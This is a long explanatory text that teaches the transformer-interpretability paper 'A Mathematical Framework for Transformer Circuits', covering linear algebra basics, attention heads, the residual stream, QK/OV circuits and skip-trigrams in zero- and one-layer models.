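# "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" as a teaching text

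## How a transformer language model works, and what was known about its insides by 2021

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, is a long web article about studying a language model's weights to work out what the model computes. The AI company Anthropic published it on 22 December 2021. A language model takes text and scores every word or piece of a word that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve these scores. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The article belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm inside a trained network, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Many people who take up the field read this article first.

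Elhage and colleagues rewrite the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that makes very small models understandable. Readers need a little matrix algebra and a basic knowledge of how transformers work to follow the paper.

### Matrices on a small example

A vector is a list of numbers, and a matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Suppose the matrix M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and v = (3, 1). Each entry of Mv comes from multiplying a row of M with v entry by entry and adding the results. The first row gives 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 and the second gives 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, so Mv = (7, 5). Each of these sums is a dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. A matrix acts linearly, so its output for the sum of two vectors is the sum of its outputs for each vector.

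The product of two matrices is the single matrix that has the same effect as applying them one after the other. Let N have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so that N keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the second to zero. The product NM, which applies M first and then N, has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) and sends v to (7, 0). The order matters, because MN has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) and sends v to (6, 3).

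The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. M has rank 2 because its outputs fill the plane. N has rank 1 because its outputs all lie on one line, and any product that includes N has rank at most 1. Rank matters for transformers because their components compress vectors. In Elhage and colleagues' example of a typical model, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) shrinks vectors of 768 numbers to 64 and then expands them back to 768. Multiplying the matrices for these two steps gives a 768-by-768 matrix with rank at most 64.

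An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue, λ. For example, the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. M leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. A negative eigenvalue means that the matrix reverses the vector's direction. Some matrices change the direction of every vector, such as the quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and their eigenvalues are complex numbers. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which for M is 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. Elhage and colleagues use the signs of eigenvalues as a rough test of whether an attention head copies words.

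### One sentence through the model

Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased its" and the model has to score what could come next. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A space is usually grouped with the word after it, so the tokens here are "The", " dog", " chased" and " its". In the paper's notation, each token is a one-hot vector t, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's own entry and 0 in all the others.

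The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and W_E t picks out the token's column. That column holds 768 numbers learned in training. Each of the four positions now has a vector, x_i for position i, and every later layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a channel between layers. The model also needs information about word order, because an attention score computed from two token vectors alone would be the same however far apart the tokens were. Many models add a position vector to x_i at the start, but the models in the paper add one only when they compute attention.

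The body of the model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. GPT-3, the large OpenAI model the paper uses as its standard of comparison, has 96 layers. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, 12 in the paper's typical model.

1. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into three shorter ones: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, each with 64 numbers.
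2. At " its", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token up to and including " its". A mask blocks later tokens, because during training they contain the answer.
3. A function, softmax, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Made-up scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0 for the four tokens become 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and after division about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. These weights form one row of the attention pattern A.
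4. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. With the weights above, the mixture at " its" draws most heavily on the value vector of " dog".
5. A fourth matrix, W_O, expands the mixture to 768 numbers, and the layer adds it to x_i.

Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the key vector's dimension before the softmax, which the paper's equations omit. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Without it, the prediction after " its" could depend only on that word, and an earlier mention of a dog would make " tail" no more likely than an earlier mention of a pilot would.

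The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies x_i by a matrix W_I to get a vector that is typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. It then passes each entry through GeLU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix shrinks the vector back to the length of x_i, and the layer adds the result to x_i. Because GeLU is not linear, the two matrices can't be combined into one, and Elhage and colleagues remove MLP layers from the models they study.

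Before each layer, layer normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale. It subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their spread, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. This keeps the numbers in a range where training goes smoothly. The paper mostly leaves layer normalisation out of its analysis, a simplification that later researchers had to revisit.

After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at " its" into about 50,000 logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of " tail" exceeds that of " own" by 2, then " tail" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that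 actually came next. To write text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. These models are also called "decoder-only" because they lack the encoder that the original 2017 transformer used for translation.

Apart from the two kinds of softmax, GeLU and the division in layer normalisation, all of this is matrix multiplication and addition. Much of a transformer can therefore be analysed with ordinary algebra, at least in principle.

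### What researchers could read by 2021

Knowing the architecture is not enough to know what a particular trained model does. The most thorough attempt to find out was the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research, began publishing in March 2020. The series was about InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, and the plan was to examine each neuron and its connections, one by one.

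Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the programme in *Zoom In*. They proposed that networks contain features, which are directions in a layer's activity that stand for something a person can understand. They also proposed that the weights between features form circuits, small subnetworks with a readable function, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. These neurons respond to curves in both photographs and synthetic images, and rotating the image shifts the response from one neuron to the next. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one form a 5×5 grid, and its strong positive entries trace the curve. The researchers then set all the weights by hand based on this understanding and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

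That is strong evidence for one family of neurons, but Olah and colleagues called their general claims speculative and gave a counterexample. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them covers 25 possible relations, so nobody can interpret it on its own. They suspected that the network was representing more features than it had neurons, which they called superposition.

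Language models had no comparable project. Elhage and colleagues describe a large literature on BERT, a transformer that learns by restoring corrupted text instead of continuing it. Some of that research plotted attention patterns and matched individual heads to grammatical relations. Critics replied that a high attention weight need not mean that a token had much influence on the output. Other researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the vectors, but the model may not use it. Both kinds of research describe what can be found inside a model, but neither explains the whole computation from input tokens to logits.

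A blogger with the pen name nostalgebraist came closer in 2020 with the logit lens, which applies W_U to the vector at some position halfway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. For " its" in the example sentence, this gives a ranking of next tokens after layer 6, another after layer 7, and so on. In GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, the rankings often came close to the final answer well before the last layer. The method works because layers add to a running total and tend to keep the same coordinates, but it is not dependable. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it fails to produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and even where it seems to work, the way a model represents a feature may drift from layer to layer. It also shows how a prediction develops, but not which component changed it. Elhage and colleagues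 start from the same additive structure, but they separate the total into its contributions and trace each one to the logits.

The algebra for doing so already existed. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks built from attention layers alone in *Attention is not all you need*. One layer turns the table of token vectors X into Σ_h P_h X W_h, where P_h is the attention pattern of head h and W_h is the product of its value and output weights. (They write tokens as rows, so their weights are on the right, whereas "A Mathematical Framework" puts them on the left.) When the result passes through a second layer, the output can be expanded into a sum with one term for each path through a head in the first layer and then a head in the second. In each term, the attention patterns depend on the input but the weight products do not. Skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged,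 so a path can also bypass a layer. With two layers of 12 heads, there are then 169 paths, of which 1 bypasses both layers, 24 use one head and 144 use two.

Dong and colleagues used these paths for a different purpose, to explain why deep attention networks work at all. They proved that without skip connections or MLP layers, and with small enough weights, the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector as layers are added. The differences between them shrink very quickly because each layer roughly cubes them. Leaving constants aside, a difference of 0.1 falls to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. They argued that skip connections prevent this convergence by supplying short paths. Their proof of this claim is weaker, because it shows only that some settings of the weights preserve the differences, and in the simplest such setting the heads contribute nothing. They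 left a tighter bound as an open problem.

### The paper's authors, aim and claims

Distill would have been the natural place to publish the new work, but the journal announced a hiatus on 2 July 2021. Its editors wrote that they increasingly doubted running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to publish their own work (Distill, 2021). Anthropic's researchers built their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, named after the Distill series, and released the paper there with exercises, informal video talks and software.

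Elhage and colleagues give safety as their motive. People keep discovering new behaviour in large models, some of it harmful, years after training, and reverse-engineering the computation might explain such problems and perhaps reveal them in advance. But the paper covers just attention-only models with at most two layers, and they describe the work as "initial, very preliminary steps". They also write that "for the most part, these mathematical observations aren't in themselves novel", and name the path decomposition of Dong and colleagues as the most striking precedent. The contribution they claim is using this algebra to find out what a trained model does.

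The paper lists twenty-five authors and marks three of them, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, as core research contributors. Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, led the project. The contributions statement credits Olah with the foundational ideas and the first draft, and Nanda with "major pedagogical improvements" to that draft. Elhage created the small models that Olah and Nanda analysed. At least six other colleagues tried out ways of explaining the ideas and reported what worked.

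## December 2021: the residual stream and the two halves of an attention head

Programmers usually write a transformer's equations in the form that runs fastest. Elhage and colleagues argue that this form is unlikely to be the easiest to understand, so they regroup the operations without changing the model's output. They begin with the residual stream, the running total at each position.

### A running sum

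Let x⁰ be the table of token vectors just after the embedding, with one vector per position. Each layer adds its output to this table, so after two layers the stream is

x² = x⁰ + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2)

and so on up to the last layer. The stream does no processing of its own. A layer reads from it by multiplying the vectors by a matrix. It writes to it by multiplying its internal results by another matrix and adding the product.

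In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda finds it less helpful for transformers to picture each layer feeding the next with a skip connection around it, though this standard picture is accurate. The skip connection carries far more information than any single layer adds, and what one layer writes is often useful only to layers two or more steps later.

Many researchers call these vectors embeddings. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" partly because a position's vector soon holds information about other tokens. In "The dog chased its", the vector at " its" starts as a description of that word alone, but after some attention layers it may also contain information about the dog. They also note that such a fully linear stream is unusual. Even ResNets, image networks built on the same kind of sum, apply a non-linear function either to the stream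 itself or whenever a layer reads from it.

Because the stream is a sum, a later layer's input splits into separate contributions. Let a¹ and a² be the internal results of layers 1 and 2, such as the neurons of an MLP layer, and let W_O¹ and W_O² be the matrices that write them to the stream. (The superscripts number the layers.) If layer 3 reads with the matrix W_I³, it receives

W_I³ x² = W_I³ x⁰ + W_I³ W_O¹ a¹ + W_I³ W_O² a²

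The product W_I³ W_O¹ connects layer 1 to layer 3 as if they were adjacent. This matrix does not appear in the program, so Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. Every pair of layers, however far apart, has virtual weights. An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so three sets of virtual weights connect each earlier layer to the head.

Virtual weights can be zero, which allows layers to share the stream without disturbing one another. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, and layer 1 adds (a, 0) while layer 2 adds (0, b). A later layer that reads only the first coordinate gets a, whatever b is. In a real model the layers use subspaces (sets of directions and all their combinations), which don't have to line up with the coordinates. An attention head typically uses 64 or 128 dimensions of a much wider stream, so two heads can easily write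 to subspaces that don't overlap.

The equations leave out layer normalisation and biases, the constants that many models add after a matrix multiplication. A model without biases can reproduce their effect with an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Elhage and colleagues also infer from the linear structure that no set of coordinate axes in the stream is special, but later work on trained models qualified this claim. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design that replaces the plain sum by giving each layer a weighted mixture of the earlier outputs.

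### Crowding and erasure

Everything that layers pass to one another at a given position has to fit into the residual stream, which has a fixed width. If each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. The first half has to pass information to the second through the stream vector at layer 25. Elhage and colleagues call such a vector a bottleneck activation and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret. This is a major reason they multiply out the weights instead of studying the stream vector directly.

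"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that in models with a wide residual stream, the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for the layers. The ratio of 100 to 1 also counts every neuron, including those that GeLU has pushed to nearly zero, which write almost nothing. The layers may therefore write much less to the stream at any one position than the ratio suggests.

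Information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, and a layer can do that only by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do this. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract roughly what they read. Some attention heads attend mainly to the present token, and the product of their output and value weights has large negative eigenvalues. If the stream contains 3u for some direction u, and such a head attends only to the present token and multiplies u by −1, it adds −3u, which cancels the 3u. Nelson Elhage's discovery of the neurons helped suggest the picture of the stream as a communication channel. The weights alone don't establish what these components are for. They may free space in general or delete information only in certain contexts.

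*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) provides better evidence. It identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. This is a problem for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by W_U to find its effect on the logits. The method relies on that output surviving to the end of the model. If a later head removes it, the method attributes to the component an effect that never reaches the prediction. Virtual weights need the same caution because they describe only the direct connection between two layers and leave out any changes made by the layers in between.

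It is less clear how common erasure is in larger models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey, still presents this "memory management" as a hypothesis. It also reports that in several models the length of the stream vector grows exponentially across layers. An early contribution therefore makes up a shrinking share of the total, even if nothing erases it.

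### Why the heads of a layer simply add up

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer, presents the outputs of attention heads as combined, rather than as separate additions to the stream. Each head h produces a result vector r^h, the mixture of value vectors, which has 64 numbers in the typical model. The layer stacks the 12 result vectors into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single large matrix, W_O^H, which appears to blend the heads together.

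In a matrix multiplication, though, each column of the matrix meets only one entry of the vector. The first 64 columns of W_O^H therefore act only on the first head's result, the next 64 only on the second head's, and so on. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks along these lines, one 768-by-64 block per head:

W_O^H [r^h1 ; r^h2 ; …] = [W_O^h1, W_O^h2, …] · [r^h1 ; r^h2 ; …] = W_O^h1 r^h1 + W_O^h2 r^h2 + …

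Nanda compares this to 2·3 + 3·4 being the same as the dot product of (2, 3) and (3, 4). Stacking lets the hardware do one large multiplication instead of twelve small ones, with the same result. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, a series of tutorials on attention, argues that the stacked version makes a simple sum look like a more complicated recombination.

Each head has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the stream, independently of the other heads in its layer. This description is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that each head has a separate function, and later researchers found heads that share a function.

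### What a head moves

Written as one line, the output of a head at position i is

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The second step is valid because each A_ij is a number and W_O is linear, so applying W_O to a weighted sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and then taking the weighted sum. The two weight matrices are now adjacent, and their product is called W_OV = W_O W_V. It turns a token's vector into what that token contributes if the head attends to it fully.

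For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The symbol ⊗ stands for a tensor product, which here pairs a matrix that acts across positions with a matrix that acts on each vector. If x is a table with one row per position, A mixes the rows and W_O W_V transforms each row separately. The three original steps fit the same notation, where Id is the identity matrix, which changes nothing:

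1. Id ⊗ W_V computes the value vector at every position and moves nothing between positions.
2. A ⊗ Id mixes the value vectors across positions and leaves their contents alone.
3. Id ⊗ W_O expands the mixture at every position.

The output is (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) x, with the first step on the right. Multiplying tensor products means multiplying the left-hand matrices together and the right-hand matrices together. The left-hand product is Id · A · Id = A and the right-hand product is W_O · Id · W_V = W_O W_V, so the output is (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x, the formula above.

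One can also write A ⊗ W_OV as an ordinary block matrix whose block for positions i and j is A_ij W_OV. For three tokens with two numbers each, that is a 6-by-6 matrix. The paper's models can take in 2,048 tokens at once, with 768 numbers each, so their matrix would have more than 1.5 million rows. Nobody would store a matrix that large, and the notation is only meant for algebra.

It also shows a link to image networks. Suppose one head always attends to the present token, another to the token before it, and a third to the token before that. Their sum, Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h, is then a convolution, the operation image networks use to apply one set of weights for each relative position. Ordinary attention is more flexible, because a head can pick out something like the previous verb, however far back it is. Elhage and colleagues hope this resemblance will help organise a transformer's weights,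 as the grids of weights between curve detectors did in InceptionV1.

### Where a head looks

The attention pattern comes from dot products of queries and keys. In matrix notation, a dot product is a row times a column, and the symbol ᵀ turns columns into rows. The score that position i gives position j is

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The query and the key have again disappeared into a product of two weight matrices, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. This matrix takes two vectors, one from the position that is attending and one from the position it might attend to, and gives a single number. For all positions together, the formula is

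A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

where softmax works on each row and the mask removes later tokens. The token vectors have to be the columns of x here, although the paper's table of notation lists x with one row per position. Students who check the shapes of the matrices may stumble over this.

W_OV doesn't appear in the formula for the attention pattern A, and W_QK affects the output only through A. A head therefore uses separate matrices to determine which tokens it attends to (W_QK) and what information it moves from them (W_OV). The paper's models add position vectors when computing the queries and keys but not the values, so these vectors are used only in the QK half.

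Nanda illustrates the difference with a hypothetical head that helps to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". The query at " in" could represent a search for the last token of a proper noun, and the key at " Tower" could mark it as one. Together they make the head attend to " Tower", but neither identifies the proper noun. The value carries the location, Paris, which earlier layers have looked up, and W_O turns it into a higher logit for " Paris". The example also shows that a head moves information, not tokens, between positions, since the word "Tower" alone doesn't contain the location.

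A head's two halves are only partly separate. Both matrices act on the same stream, and training adjusts them together, so they usually complement each other. The attention pattern also depends on x, which makes the head as a whole non-linear even though W_OV is linear.

Queries, keys and values now look like intermediate results. If every key doubles and every query halves, the scores don't change, so the size of a key on its own has no meaning. Only the two products matter. In the typical model each has rank at most 64, so at least 704 of the 768 independent directions in a token's vector don't affect what the head moves. Moving more than 64 numbers' worth of information between two positions in the same layer takes a second head with the same attention pattern, and Elhage and colleagues note that models sometimes use one.

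With W_OV^h for each head, a whole attention layer takes one line:

x¹ = x⁰ + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x⁰

The first term is the residual stream passing through unchanged. One could treat it as another head whose attention pattern and W_OV are both the identity matrix, but Elhage and colleagues keep it separate because it behaves differently from a real head.

### One head on three tokens

The text "The dog chased" is short enough that we can work through an attention head by hand. In this example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the head has one, so each query, key and value is a single number. The token vectors and weights are invented. W_Q is the row (1, 0), W_K is the row (0, 1) and W_V is the row (1, 2). W_O is a column with entries 1 and −1.

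| Token | Vector x | Query | Key | Value | W_O × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| " dog" | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 | (4, −4) |
| " chased" | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | (3, −3) |

At " chased" the query is 1, so the scores for the three tokens are 1·0 = 0, 1·2 = 2 and 1·1 = 1. (Dividing by the square root of the head's dimension changes nothing, because the dimension is 1.) The exponentials are 1, 7.389 and 2.718, with a total of 11.107, and softmax gives the weights in the last row below. At " dog" the query is 0, so both available scores are 0 and the two weights are equal. "The" can attend only to itself. The full attention pattern A is:

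| Attending position | "The" | " dog" | " chased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| " dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| " chased" | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |

The mixture of values at " chased" is 0.090·1 + 0.665·4 + 0.245·3 = 3.485. W_O expands it to (3.485, −3.485), and adding this to the stream vector (1, 1) gives (4.485, −2.485). At " dog" the mixture is 0.5·1 + 0.5·4 = 2.5, so the vector changes from (0, 2) to (2.5, −0.5). At "The" it changes from (1, 0) to (2, −1).

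The merged matrices give the same numbers. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the score is the first entry of the attending vector times the second entry of the vector it attends to. For " chased" and " dog" that is 1·2 = 2, as before. W_OV = W_O W_V has rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Multiplying it by each of the three token vectors gives (1, −1), (4, −4) and (3, −3), the last column of the first table. The sum of these vectors, weighted by 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, is again (3.485, −3.485).

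Changing one half of the head does not change the other. If W_O has entries 0 and 1 instead, A stays the same and the output at " chased" becomes (0, 3.485). If W_Q is changed to (−1, 0), with the original W_O, the three contributions stay the same, but the scores at " chased" become 0, −2 and −1, which give weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The head then attends mostly to "The", and its output shrinks to (1.760, −1.760).

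The example also shows the effect of low rank. Everything this head writes is a multiple of (1, −1). A token with the vector (2, −1) would contribute nothing, however strongly the head attended to it, because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0.

### Why models don't run this way

Elhage and colleagues warn that multiplying by the merged matrices in a working model would be "horribly inefficient". With a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads, W_V and W_O have 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together, while their product W_OV has 589,824. Applying W_OV to a vector gives the same result as applying W_V and then W_O, but takes six times as many multiplications.

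Using the merged matrices can also take more memory, as McCormick (2025) explains in the third part of *Patterns and Messages*. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. With 12 heads, and 64 numbers in each key and value, that takes 12 × 2 × 64 = 1,536 numbers per token in each layer. Storing the full-length vectors that the merged matrices produce would take 18,432. To save memory, a program could instead store only the token's own vector of 768 numbers, which all the heads can share, but each head would then have to compare vectors of 768 numbers instead of 64.

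The Chinese company DeepSeek's models make a compromise of this kind. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer compresses a token's vector to 512 numbers and stores this one short version for all its heads. The program then regroups the products, much as the paper does. It applies the key matrix to the query and compares the result directly with the stored vector, whereas the usual method would expand the stored vector into keys and values again at every step. McCormick credits this design with the idea of merging the matrices, and only later found that interpretability researchers already used it.

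Even DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fully merge W_Q and W_K. Like many recent models, it marks word order by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so no single W_QK works for every distance between tokens. The model therefore handles position with a separate set of 64-number queries and keys, and adds their scores to those from the merged matrices. By McCormick's estimate, attention then takes about as much compute as it would with 576-dimensional heads, compared with 128-dimensional heads in the ordinary method.

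## December 2021: models with no layers and with one layer

Merging a head's weight matrices would slow a model down, but it makes a small model readable. Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers at all. It embeds the present token and unembeds it again, so the whole model is a product of two matrices:

T = W_U W_E

This product is a table of logits with a column for every present token and a row for every possible next token. Without attention, the prediction can depend only on the present token, so the model does best by matching bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token directly follows another. Suppose " its" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed by " own" 200 times and by " tail" 10 times. The loss is lowest when the model gives these two tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 after " its". The corresponding logits are the natural logarithms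 of these probabilities, −1.61 and −4.61, up to a constant added to the whole column. The model then treats " own" as 20 times as probable as " tail", even in a sentence about a dog.

The match can only be approximate. The table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, but every prediction passes through a vector of 768 numbers, so the table's rank is at most 768.

Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U should not undo the embedding. If W_U W_E were the identity matrix, each token would give the highest logit to itself, and the model would repeat the same token, as in " its its its". Some models save memory by using the transpose of W_E as W_U. The product W_Eᵀ W_E is symmetric, so by itself it would give " Obama" after " Barack" the same logit as " Barack" after " Obama".

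Larger models also seem to pass through a bigram stage. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) uses the main terms of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, to explain why transformers learn bigram-like patterns early in training.

### Multiplying out one layer

A one-layer attention-only model places a set of attention heads between the embedding and the unembedding. In tensor notation it is a product of three factors:

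T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The first Id in the middle factor is again the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, as one would turn a(1 + b)c into ac + abc:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls this step path expansion. As in the expansion by Dong and colleagues, each term is one route through the model, but here the routes run from the input tokens to the logits. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 routes, one through each head and one that bypasses them all.

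The first term is the direct path, which is the zero-layer model again. It moves no information between positions, so it can affect only bigram statistics. It no longer matches them exactly, because the heads predict some of the same pairs. Every transformer contains this term, and in larger models it often seems to supply pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

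Each of the other terms belongs to one head. The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E is the head's OV circuit. From right to left, it embeds the attended token, applies the head's value and output weights, and converts the result to logits. The column for " dog" lists how much full attention to " dog" would raise or lower the logit of each possible next token.

The attention pattern A^h depends on a second table. Replacing x with W_E t in the formula for attention gives

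A^h = softmax*(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t)

where the star stands for the mask on later tokens. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E is the QK circuit, and each entry is the score that one token gives another when it attends. Both circuits run from tokens to tokens, so a reader never has to guess what a coordinate of the residual stream means. To deal with layer normalisation, Elhage and colleagues normalise the columns of W_E in advance when they compute these tables for one-layer models.

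The formula for A^h leaves out position, but a few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly by position, for example to the current or previous token. They can do this because the position vectors consist of sine and cosine waves. One pair of coordinates for position p is (cos ωp, sin ωp), where ω is the wave's frequency. If W_QK rotates the pair for an earlier position s by the angle ω before comparing the two pairs, their dot product is cos(ω(p − s − 1)). This is largest at the previous token, where s = p − 1. With a single frequency, the dot product is equally large at positions a whole number of periods away, but adding the dot products for several frequencies singles out the previous token.

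### Running the model twice

The logits are not a linear function of the tokens, because the attention patterns depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which they run the model twice on the same text. In the first run they record every head's attention pattern, which depends only on the QK circuits. In the second run they freeze the attention patterns, meaning that they insert the recorded ones instead of computing new ones. The remaining operations are all matrix multiplications and additions, so the logits are now linear in the tokens.

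In the example sentence "The dog chased its", the head attended from " its" to " dog" with a weight of 0.61. Suppose the OV circuit's entry for " dog" and " tail" is 2, and the other three tokens have no effect on " tail". The head then adds 0.61 × 2 = 1.22 to the logit of " tail". If the head doesn't change the logit of " own", the probability of " tail" relative to " own" is multiplied by e^1.22, or about 3.4. The direct path had made " own" 20 times as probable as " tail", and the head reduces this to about 6 times.

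The frozen model exactly matches the real model only on the text for which the patterns were recorded. If " pilot" replaces " dog", the frozen model still gives that position a weight of 0.61, but the real model computes a new weight from the key of " pilot".

### Reading a skip-trigram

Each effect of a head on the prediction involves three tokens. The destination is the current token, the source is the token the head attends to, and the out token is a possible next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues write this as [source] … [destination][out] and call it a skip-trigram, since any number of tokens may come between the source and the destination. The QK circuit has an entry for the destination and the source, and the OV circuit has one for the source and the out token. If both entries are large, the head has learned the skip-trigram. In the example, a large QK entry for " its"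 and " dog" and a large OV entry for " dog" and " tail" would together give " dog … its tail".

On this reading, a one-layer model is a bigram model plus one skip-trigram model for each head. QK entries are comparable only within one destination token, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output, so scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as 10, 12, 11 and 10. An entry near zero doesn't prove that the model lacks a skip-trigram, since another head may already cover it. The attention given to all source tokens also adds up to 1, so more attention to one leaves less for the others. A 2023 proof used this constraint to show that one-layer models can do more than any table of skip-trigrams.

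### What the tables contain

Elhage and colleagues chose source tokens that showed interesting behaviour and, for each, listed the destination and out tokens with the largest entries in the tables. They also released fuller tables that they had not picked by hand. Schoeninger (2023), in notes for a company reading group, gives the formula that ranks the source tokens in the fuller tables. It multiplies the largest QK entry by the largest OV entry and by the token's frequency to the power 0.1. With such a small exponent, a token 1,000 times as common as another gets only about twice the weight.

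The examples below come from the paper. Schoeninger and another reader's notes, *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, describe several of them in words.

| Source | Destination | Out | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| `perfect` | `are`, `looks`, `is`, `provides` | `perfect`, also `super`, `absolute`, `pure` | Ordinary English |
| `Ralph` with a space before it | `R` | `alph` | A name without a space before it |
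| `lambda` | `$\` | `lambda` | LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\lambda` prints a Greek letter |
| `nbsp` | `>&` | `nbsp` | HTML, where `&nbsp;` is a space that doesn't break across lines |
| `<tbody>` | `<` | `td` | An HTML table |
| `open` | `,` | `rb`, `wb`, `r`, `w` | Python, where these codes set how a program opens a file |
| New line with two tabs | New line with one tab | `else`, `elif`, `except` | Python, after an indented block ends |
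| `Israel` | `K` | `nes` | The Knesset, Israel's parliament |

The first four rows show copying, which takes up a very large share of the capacity of most heads in the one-layer models. The OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. The head therefore repeats " perfect" after " looks" but would not repeat it after a word that " perfect" rarely follows.

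The second row results from how tokenizers treat spaces. " Ralph" with a leading space is common enough to have its own token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in such words. When the current token is "R", they attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Many other skip-trigrams depend on the tokenizer. The Python row, for instance, works only because a line break and the tabs after it form a single token, which shows how far the next line is indented.

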